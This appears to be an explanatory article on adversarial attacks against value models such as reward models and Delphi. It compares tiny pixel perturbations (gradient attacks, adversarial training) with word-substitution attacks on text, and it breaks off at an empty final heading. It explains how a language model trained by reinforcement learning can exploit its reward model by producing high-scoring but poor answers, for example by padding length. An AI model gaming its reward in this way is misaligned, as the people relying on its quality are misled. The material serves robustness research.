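# Discrete text versus continuous inputs in adversarial attacks on value models

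## Value models, optimizers and the two kinds of input

A value model is a learned function that gives a score or verdict on how good a text, an action or a situation is. AI developers use value models in place of human judgment when asking a person every time would be too slow. An adversarial attack on a value model is a search for inputs that the model gets wrong. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are known to be vulnerable to such attacks, because a change to the pixels too small for anyone to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the discovery of this weakness in deep neural networks to 2013. Many value models take text instead, and words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. How much protection that gives matters to anyone who trains a chatbot on a learned score, and it bears on a longer dispute about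 whether a powerful optimizer could safely pursue values learned from human data.

### What a value model does

For chatbots the important kind is the reward model, which learns from human preferences between answers. A person sees one prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and the developers collect a great many such choices. They then take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and its answer, and adjust the whole until the chosen answers get higher numbers than the rejected ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the usual rule, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

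P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. Because of this, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, says the absolute score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, so a high score signals a preference but need not match the chance that the answer is correct. The model also gives a score to any string, including strings unlike any that raters compared, for which no human choice has determined the right score.

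Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update rule changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both procedures are optimizers, meaning processes that look for inputs with a high score, and so is an attacker's search program. Lambert describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective", a substitute for what people want that can diverge from it under strong optimization.

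Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is a different kind of value model, one that classifies moral judgments. It takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that they trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Its verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time on situations held back from training.

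A verdict like this can serve the same purpose as a reward score. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to re-rank sentences from a story-writing model and kept the most morally positive ones. Human raters found the resulting stories more prosocial than those from the alternatives. *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier and longer account by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), mentions follow-up work in which other researchers used Delphi to align reinforcement-learning agents with social norms in text-based games.

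### Words and pixels

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns each token into an embedding, a list of real numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on those numbers.

Text is a discrete input, which means that no sentence lies between two that differ by a single token. One of Delphi's test sentences, "killing a bear to save a child", has seven tokens if each word counts as one. The smallest edit that keeps its length is to swap one token for another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 350,000 such swaps (seven places, 49,999 replacements each), and each gives a visibly different sentence. Most of these sentences are nonsense. Some mean nearly the same as the original, such as the version with "rescue" in place of "save", and others mean something else altogether.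 Replacing "save" with "please" changes Delphi's verdict from "it's okay" to "it's wrong", as it should.

Suppose a patch of four grey pixels has brightness values of 118, 120, 121 and 119, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. Nobody would notice if the first value rose to 119. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the usual rules let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, according to *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019). Each pixel in the patch can then take 17 values, so the patch has 17 × 17 × 17 × 17 = 83,521 versions, which all look much the same. Strictly speaking, images are discrete too, because stored brightness values are whole numbers. But the steps are so fine that researchers treat the scale as continuous, and one can turn any patch into any other through a series of changes that are each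 too small to see.

Continuity matters to an attacker mainly because it allows the use of the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. For an image, the gradient has one entry per pixel value. An attacker who knows the model's internals can compute it, take a small step along it, and get another valid image. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe two obstacles to doing this with text. It is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and there is no gradient with respect to a discrete input. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a step along it may well produce a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word.

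A text model takes discrete tokens as input, but it converts them to embeddings and then computes with real numbers, just as an image classifier does. Someone with full access to the model can alter the embeddings directly instead of choosing tokens. A chatbot user can't, and neither can a language model in training, because its answers reach the reward model as tokens.

### Nearby changes and free search

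Broadly, an adversarial example is an input found by search on which a model's output is wrong by the standard it was meant to learn. For reward models, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) counts an attack that edits a rejected answer as successful when the edited answer scores higher than the one people chose.

Much of the literature defines adversarial examples more narrowly. NIST describes them as inputs whose classification an attacker can change, often with only a minimal perturbation (the change made to the starting input). In its image example, people still recognise the original class. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to making small changes part of the definition. They argue that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied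 it.

The two definitions reflect two questions that are easy to confuse. One concerns nearby perturbation, that is, whether a small change to a given input can flip the verdict. Belinkov and Glass write the standard version as a minimisation that starts from an input x and seeks the closest x′ to which the model gives a different label.

The other concerns whether an optimizer that may produce any input can find a bad one that scores high. This free search has no starting point, so there is no distance to keep small. The optimizer looks for the highest-scoring input it can produce, which is a problem if that input is a poor answer.

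Real attackers fall at various places between these extremes, and Gilmer and colleagues sort them by what they are free to do:

- One attacker gets a random input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect.
- A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter must preserve the content, but can crop it or re-film it off a television screen, since the viewers will not mind.
- Someone in disguise who walks past a face-recognition camera can look like anybody, provided the guards see nothing odd.
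- A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement.
- A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything at all up to its camera.

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed the work on defending models against perturbations, most of it about images. They found that nearly every paper assumed something close to the most restricted attacker, who must start from an input drawn from ordinary data and can change it only slightly, within a fixed limit. They could not find a real product or service where the change had to be undetectable. Researchers often motivate the work with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over.

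An optimizer trained on a value model is, like the thief, almost free to choose its input. In reinforcement learning, the language model starts from a prompt rather than a finished answer, and it can write anything its parameters allow. Tamber and colleagues therefore treat the language model in training as an adversary of its own reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far the model's general writing habits move but doesn't keep it close to any particular good answer. Best-of-N sampling is milder because it only selects among answers the language model would have written anyway.

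Attacks also differ from reinforcement learning in their aim. An attacker tries to make the value model err, whereas reinforcement learning only raises the score, and a bad answer with a high score is a by-product. If the highest-scoring texts within the optimizer's reach are excellent, it does no harm, even if many mediocre texts score somewhat too high. Scoring good answers too low loses some quality, but the optimizer does not move toward those answers. The dangerous error is an overestimate large enough for a bad answer to outscore every good answer the optimizer could have found.

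Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker with fewer restrictions can always mimic one with more. So if swapping a few words can make a value model score a bad answer above all the good ones, that text is also available to an unrestricted search. But finding no such text among small edits to ordinary answers doesn't show that none exists elsewhere.

Jiang and colleagues, for example, tested Delphi on 259 situations that they wrote by adding context to simple acts, as with the bear. Whenever the added context changed people's judgments, Delphi's verdicts moved in the same direction. The researchers chose these small changes for their meaning and were not looking for errors. The public demo, by contrast, let people type anything they liked, and Jiang and colleagues report that it drew over four million queries. The queries that Delphi got wrong included trade-offs such as "mass genocide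 for greater good", a type of case scarce in its training data. The 92.8% result did not reveal this weakness because the test situations came from the same collection as the training data. More generally, Gilmer and colleagues note that error on held-out data need not reveal such failures. They class the problem under Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once people optimize for it.

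### Rare, hard to find, easy to notice

Because text is discrete, using it as input could protect a value model by making failures rarer, harder to find, or easier to notice. It could have some of these effects without the others, or none of them, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A value model's failure rate is the share of inputs on which its score is badly wrong, so it depends on which inputs one counts. The rate may be tiny among the answers that a chatbot ordinarily writes and large among all possible strings of the same length, most of which are gibberish that no rater ever saw.

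How hard failures are to find depends on the search budget, meaning the number of candidates, steps or model queries an optimizer may use. An optimizer can quickly find even a one-in-a-billion failure if each step raises the score a little and so shows where to search next. Experiments use large budgets for this reason. Tamber and colleagues let their word-editing attacks try 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps, about 131,000 in all, and warn that smaller budgets can make a model look misleadingly robust. A search that finds no failures shows that they are hard to find with that method and budget, but they may still be common.

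The clearest advantage of text seems to be that people can see when it has been changed. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that readers easily perceive even small edits, and that an edit can alter the meaning so much that people can no longer give the original answer either. But this helps only when someone reads the text. A reinforcement-learning run can score far more answers than anyone will read, so a string that any reader would reject at a glance can keep collecting reward. Once people do see a failure, they can use it to improve the model. Delphi's developers, for example, gathered the public queries that it had got wrong, asked crowdworkers to judge them, and trained an improved version on the results.

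## How tiny pixel changes flip an image model's answer

An image classifier scores each category and answers with the one that scores highest. To change the answer, an attacker slightly alters the pixel values of a photograph that the classifier gets right. The method can be written in one line and needs little computing. Researchers agree much less on why it works. The reason matters for value models because some of the proposed causes apply only to continuous inputs, while others would affect a model that reads text just as much.

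### The attack step by step

The attacker first sets a limit, ε (epsilon), on how much each pixel value can change, such as the usual 8 steps for CIFAR-10. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once. This limit is a rough substitute for requiring that nobody notice the changes.

The next step borrows the machinery of training. During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and a standard algorithm computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The same algorithm can compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

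x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct category, and ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε, up if that increases the loss and down if it doesn't.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

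A single large step relies on the gradient at the starting image, which may be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value past the limit back to it. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value that starts at 118 and keeps a positive gradient goes to 120, 122, 124 and 126, then stays there.

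In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were nearly the same. So an attacker with access to the gradient doesn't need a lucky starting point or a long search. The hardest test on CIFAR-10 in the paper used only 20 steps.

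An attacker without access to a model's internals can often compute the perturbation on another model and reuse it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that separately trained networks often misclassify the same altered image, and often choose the same wrong category. Averaging several models helped little. Twelve averaged networks still got 91.1% of the altered digits wrong when the attack targeted all twelve together.

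### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained all this with simple arithmetic. Take a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the smallest step in a stored image is 1/255, and let m be the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. If the attacker moves every input by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

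150,528 × m / 255 ≈ 590m.

Changing a single input of average weight from black to white would add only m to the score. If the direction of each change is random, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388, so if the weights are of similar size, the score shifts by about 388m / 255 ≈ 1.5m. Random noise therefore has almost no effect, while an aligned change of the same size per pixel shifts the score nearly 400 times as much.

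Tiny pixel changes can shift the score a lot mainly because images have so many inputs. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixel values, so the same 1/255 step would shift the score by about 3m, and attacks on MNIST therefore use a much larger ε. An attack with ε at a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate of a purely linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on digits with random noise of the same size. It still failed on 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, as one would expect if the direction of the change is what matters.

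The explanation assumes that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly close to an ordinary image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false, because the networks were less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. This rules out the strict version of the explanation. A looser version, in which many small effects mostly add up, may still be right, since the one-step attack works.

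In text the sum has far fewer terms, since a 200-token answer has only 200 places to change. A search can still collect many small gains by picking a slightly higher-scoring word at each place, but every change is a visible edit. Someone who can alter the embeddings has many more terms to work with. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a 200-token text has 819,200 inputs, over five times as many as the photograph.

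### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Another explanation puts the cause in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the category but that people don't notice. Training rewards a classifier for using anything predictive, so the classifier learns to use these patterns. An attacker can then change the pixels slightly so that the patterns indicate a different category.

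Their definitions assume two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning the feature tends to point to the right category. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the allowed change to each image that lowers y · f(x) the most. The patterns in question are useful but not robust.

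To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images so that an ordinary classifier put each one in a randomly chosen category, then relabelled the images to match. A picture of a dog might get a faint perturbation toward "cat" and the label "cat". To a person, the altered images look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. The network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a simplified version of the large ImageNet photo collection.

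A harsher version of the experiment gave all images of one category the same wrong label, so the features people can see consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% and 64.4%. It could only have learned the correct categories from the perturbations, so the perturbations carried real information about them. The result also suggests that attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data pick up similar faint patterns.

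Predictive features can't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite some, built by another researcher, that don't use these features, and a new network learns nothing from training on them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these as a separate class, "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one trained network.

The definition of a useful but fragile feature covers discrete inputs such as text as well as continuous ones, because the set of allowed changes can be anything, including word swaps. For example, if raters tend to prefer longer answers, then length predicts their choices, and a reward model trained on those choices may learn to reward length. An optimizer can then raise an answer's score by adding words without adding quality. Readers can see that the answer is long, so the weakness doesn't depend on the change being invisible.

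### Boundaries that are almost right

A classifier can also be wrong on inputs so rare that they never turn up in testing. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using an artificial problem in which the right answer is always known. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the model must tell which sphere the point is on.

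They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. Then they searched for errors with projected gradient descent, keeping every candidate on its sphere so that it remained a valid input. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

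A simpler network, whose boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid, shows how a model can be so accurate and still wrong. After the network had trained on a million points, well over half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes were the wrong length, which put part of the boundary on the wrong side of one of the spheres. Yet this network also made no errors on 20 million random points. A typical point has a small component along every axis, so the errors in the axis lengths average out, but a search can find the unusual points where they don't.

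For points on a high-dimensional sphere, Gilmer and colleagues proved that any model with a small share of errors must have an error close to most points. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole, so even a small patch of errors is close to almost every point. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. For n = 500, cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles this limit, from 2.33/22.4 (about 0.10) to 4.75/22.4 (about 0.21).

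The bound is much weaker for photographs, which aren't spread evenly over a sphere. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay 6.59 away on average. An actual network's errors covered 0.7% of the digits and lay 1.3 away, so geometry did not force them to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples on real images.

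The bound has no direct counterpart for text because text has no agreed measure of distance. But the gap between what tests find and what a search finds doesn't depend on distance, so it can occur with text too.

More recent work traces adversarial examples to superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap and interfere slightly with one another. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can craft inputs that activate unusual combinations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause, while noting that no explanation is widely accepted. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that stops using fragile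 features has fewer features to represent.

If superposition is a cause, it should affect text models too. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 internal numbers. Discrete input limits the attacker to internal states that some string of tokens can produce, but it doesn't remove the overlap between features.

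### Training on attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it the right answers for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss, while in the outer part the developer looks for parameters θ that keep even that loss low. In practice, each training step runs projected gradient descent to perturb a batch of images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. Finding the worst perturbation is harder when the input is text.

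On MNIST, the hardened network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, the hardened network's accuracy was 45.8% under attack and 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training. Network size mattered a great deal, because a hardened classifier must put the whole box of allowed changes around each training image on the right side of a boundary, while an ordinary one only has to do this for the image itself. Small networks couldn't do this and ended up giving the same answer for every image.

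Defenses have improved since then but remain incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened models from RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. The best results for two of its tests are below, alongside those from 2017.

| Test | Limit per pixel value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
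| CIFAR-10, most robust model in Bunzel's comparison | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, most robust model in Bunzel's comparison | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leaderboard uses a tougher set of attacks than Mądry and colleagues did, so the gain on CIFAR-10 is, if anything, larger than it looks. Defended models are still less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended models, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better results may now be possible.

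Models without such training remain just as fragile. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three image models of different sizes on finding pictures that match a given one, and reports that perturbations of at most 3/255 drove the retrieval score below 1.6% for all three, so a larger model was no safer. Attackers can use the same kind of continuous input against language models that accept images.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that robustness on CIFAR-10 improves with more computing and better data but seems to level off short of 100%. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that the best model got wrong. The attack had changed what those pictures showed while staying within its limit on pixel changes, so some of the answers counted as errors may not be wrong.

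### Attacks that change human judgments

If a hardened model relies on the same features as people, an attack on it should also change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with photographs of nine kinds of animal. They computed perturbations against ordinary and hardened models, showed people each altered picture for a fifth of a second, and asked which animal it was.

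Gaziv and colleagues measured the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Each image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so the largest possible distance between two images is about 388. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They concentrated on changes of up to 30, a range in which random noise doesn't affect people's answers.

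At size 30, perturbations computed on a hardened model made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations computed on an ordinary model had almost no effect on people. People's responses matched the hardened model's closely but not completely, since people typically needed a change about twice as large as a similar hardened network did.

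These changes are visible, though small compared with the distance between two photographs. A change of size 30, spread evenly, moves each pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255, five times the limit in the ImageNet test above. If a dog now has the visible features of a cat, people can reasonably answer "cat", and a model that does the same agrees with the human standard. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the result as a sign that better training could eventually remove most adversarial examples.

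Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the best hardened ImageNet models and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. The search adjusted the 130 numbers that controlled an image generator, using the models' outputs but not their gradients. Because it didn't start from a photograph, it could end up far from any natural image. Sixty people then chose between the two models' answers for 1,008 such pictures.

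Each model agreed with people on about half of the pictures made to target it (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The design fixes the average at 50%, because when two models always disagree, exactly one of them matches any given person. But a model whose boundaries matched people's would have agreed with them much more often than the other models, and none did.

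This complication doesn't affect the results for 17 other hardened models, which had no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to human judgment than the rest.

Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and their pictures lay outside that region. Goodfellow and colleagues found a cruder form of the problem in 2014, when a digit classifier gave more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98% of images of pure random noise. They could fix this with training, but a single gradient step from noise still produced images that fooled the network. A language model being trained on a reward score can, in much the same way, produce text unlike anything the scoring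 model was trained on.

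## Why text has no imperceptible change, and what an edit costs in meaning

When an attacker changes an image, the limit ε on the change to each pixel value keeps the edit hard to see and the right answer the same. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel value has moved by 8 steps out of 255. If the classifier's answer changes, researchers can therefore count an error without having a person check the image. This method sometimes fails, as with the attacked CIFAR-10 images that people also misclassified, but it works well enough for whole test sets. No limit on text edits does both, so whether an attack fooled a text model depends on how the edit affected the meaning.

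### The search for a textual ε

Researchers who attack text models have mostly kept the form of the image rule. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) writes it as

G(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where x is the original text, x′ is the edited one, and G is a measure of distance that stands in for what a reader would notice. The difficulty is finding a suitable G.

The simplest way to measure an edit is to count the words it changes. Take the advice "you should not take this medicine with alcohol". Deleting "not" changes one word and makes the advice dangerous, while "Avoid drinking while on these tablets" gives the same advice as the original but shares no words with it. A stricter limit on word changes doesn't help, because any limit that allows edits must allow a one-word change, which can reverse the meaning. Counting letters has the same problem, since changing one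 letter turns "not" into "now".

Early attacks used such counts anyway, according to *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), and later ones moved to measures of meaning. Asking people to judge every edit would be too expensive, so attacks usually use a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. They allow only edits that keep the lists for the original and edited texts similar. But the encoder is also a learned model, so unlike the subtraction that measures a change in a pixel, it has errors that a search can find. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking these checking models directly.

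The right score for an answer can depend on any of its details. Building a measure that reliably separates edits that change the right score from edits that don't would therefore require much of the judgment that the value model is supposed to learn.

### Four constraints in place of one

Readers can always tell two different texts apart side by side, so Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, reject a single limit on edits. They define a successful attack as an edit that fools the model and meets whichever of four constraints the situation calls for. They illustrate each constraint with an altered version of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it.

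| Constraint | What the edit must do | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Keep the meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | Add no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Keep most of the characters | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Look like an unaltered text | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

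Attackers face different constraints. A plagiarist trying to get a paper past a checker has to keep the grammar intact. Someone distributing an illegally copied document can leave signs of alteration, because its readers, like viewers of a pirated boxing match, don't mind them.

An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, for which changing "why" to "wherefore" can change the correct label. This problem is common with reward models. If an edit replaces plain words in a chatbot's answer with stilted synonyms, the meaning stays the same but the answer reads worse, so it should get a somewhat lower score.

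Morris and colleagues then checked two well-known attacks, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm, against these constraints. Both swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. The classifiers, including BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, labeled film and business reviews as positive or negative. For each attack on each set of reviews, the researchers picked 100 successful edits at random. Ten crowdworkers compared each edit with the original and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

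Morris and colleagues set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked whether the two texts were "similar", and people tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs.

TextFooler's edits can change the meaning of a review. In one case, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and the classifier's verdict went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. This counted as a successful attack, although a reader could well take the new phrase as mild praise.

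A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by the genetic algorithm. Judges shown a mix of real and altered film reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It kept the same search but required closer synonyms and closer sentence encodings, with cutoffs based on crowdworkers' ratings, and it rejected any edit that added an error the grammar checker could detect. The average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the reviews. The attack success rate on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Most of the drop came from requiring closer synonyms. Without that rule, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%.

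So the original success rates greatly overstate how often a harmless word swap fools the model. The strict rates probably understate it, because cutoffs that make the average edit acceptable also reject some good edits, and because swapping single words is only one way to rephrase a sentence. Some of the surviving edits are plainly harmless, such as changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which flipped BERT's classification from negative to positive.

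In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked into why the swaps are so poor by examining 26,600 replacements from an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word as used in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". They used software to identify each word's sense, so these percentages are approximate.

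Other attacks choose replacements that are close to the original word in an embedding space, or remove the word and use a language model to fill the gap. Chiang and Lee found that a list of 30 such candidates contained, on average, less than one synonym in the right sense. The language model's lists sometimes included antonyms, because a word's opposite usually fits the same gap.

### How readers see edited texts

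In a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine word-swapping attacks. They used over 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words, from three collections of film and business reviews. Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts one at a time, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Participants then compared some altered texts with the originals.

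People gave the altered texts their original label 71.86% of the time, compared with 88.78% for unaltered texts, so the edits account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on altered texts. For two attacks that use a language model to propose words that fit the context, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than chance. For four others, including TextFooler at 85.9%, the figure was not statistically different from that for unaltered texts.

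A positive or negative label depends on little of a text's content, so TextFooler usually keeps the sentiment of a review, even though the raters in the study by Morris and colleagues weren't sure that it kept the meaning. A value model's score often has to reflect more of the content, because the quality of an answer may depend on a dose, a date or a name that has no effect on its tone.

Participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the unaltered texts. In the altered texts they suspected, they identified 45% of the changed words. They rated the edits 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4 for how well they preserved the meaning. Changing a larger share of the words made texts less clear and more suspicious, but it had no measurable effect on whether people still gave the original label, which is further evidence that counting words can't replace ε.

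A more recent study, *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025), found less suspicion. Crowdworkers rated short film reviews from 1 (surely written by a person and unaltered) to 5 (surely altered by a computer). Altered reviews averaged 2.42 and originals 2.05. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, people suspected 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Either way, the gap is ten points, compared with 39 in the earlier survey. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference, since only three of the four were word swaps, but the wording of the question clearly matters a lot.

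Tonni and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how suspicious people found a text and eleven automatic measures of its similarity to the original. But an attacker can search for edits that look less suspicious. The researchers trained a model to predict people's ratings and had TextFooler avoid edits with high predicted suspicion. Annotators then preferred the new version in 18 of 23 pairs.

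*LBA* (2026) introduces an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels, and compares it with four older attacks of the same kind. Ten volunteers labelled the altered texts. For short film reviews (about 20 words), their labels matched the originals 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the attack. For long reviews (about 215 words), they matched 87% to 91% of the time with the new attack and three of the older ones, but only 64% with the remaining attack, which changed about a fifth of the words. The new attack replaced an average of two or three words in the short reviews and about eight in the long ones.

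Length seems to help the attacker. A long review expresses its opinion in many places, so eight odd words don't hide it, but three odd words may hide the opinion in a single sentence. The answers that reward models score are often closer in length to the long reviews. Odd wording is still common, though. The new attack fooled one chatbot by replacing "notch" with "buttocks" and "prompt" with "expeditious", and the language model GPT-4o rated only 28% to 38% of altered short reviews as fully understandable.

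The attack also had to change more words to fool a stronger model. It replaced 19.8% of the words in short reviews to fool GPT-4o, compared with 14.0% for BERT, and its success rate was lower on GPT-4o (72%) than on BERT (91%).

Language models can also write the altered text instead of swapping words. *Q-FAKER* (2025) does this for messages that a filter should catch and reports, based on ratings by four people, that the altered messages keep their meaning and sound natural. The panel is very small, but the result is plausible because a language model can rephrase a whole sentence to suit its context. The older finding that attacks on text ruin its meaning therefore holds best for short texts and crude word swaps.

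### Characters that readers can't see

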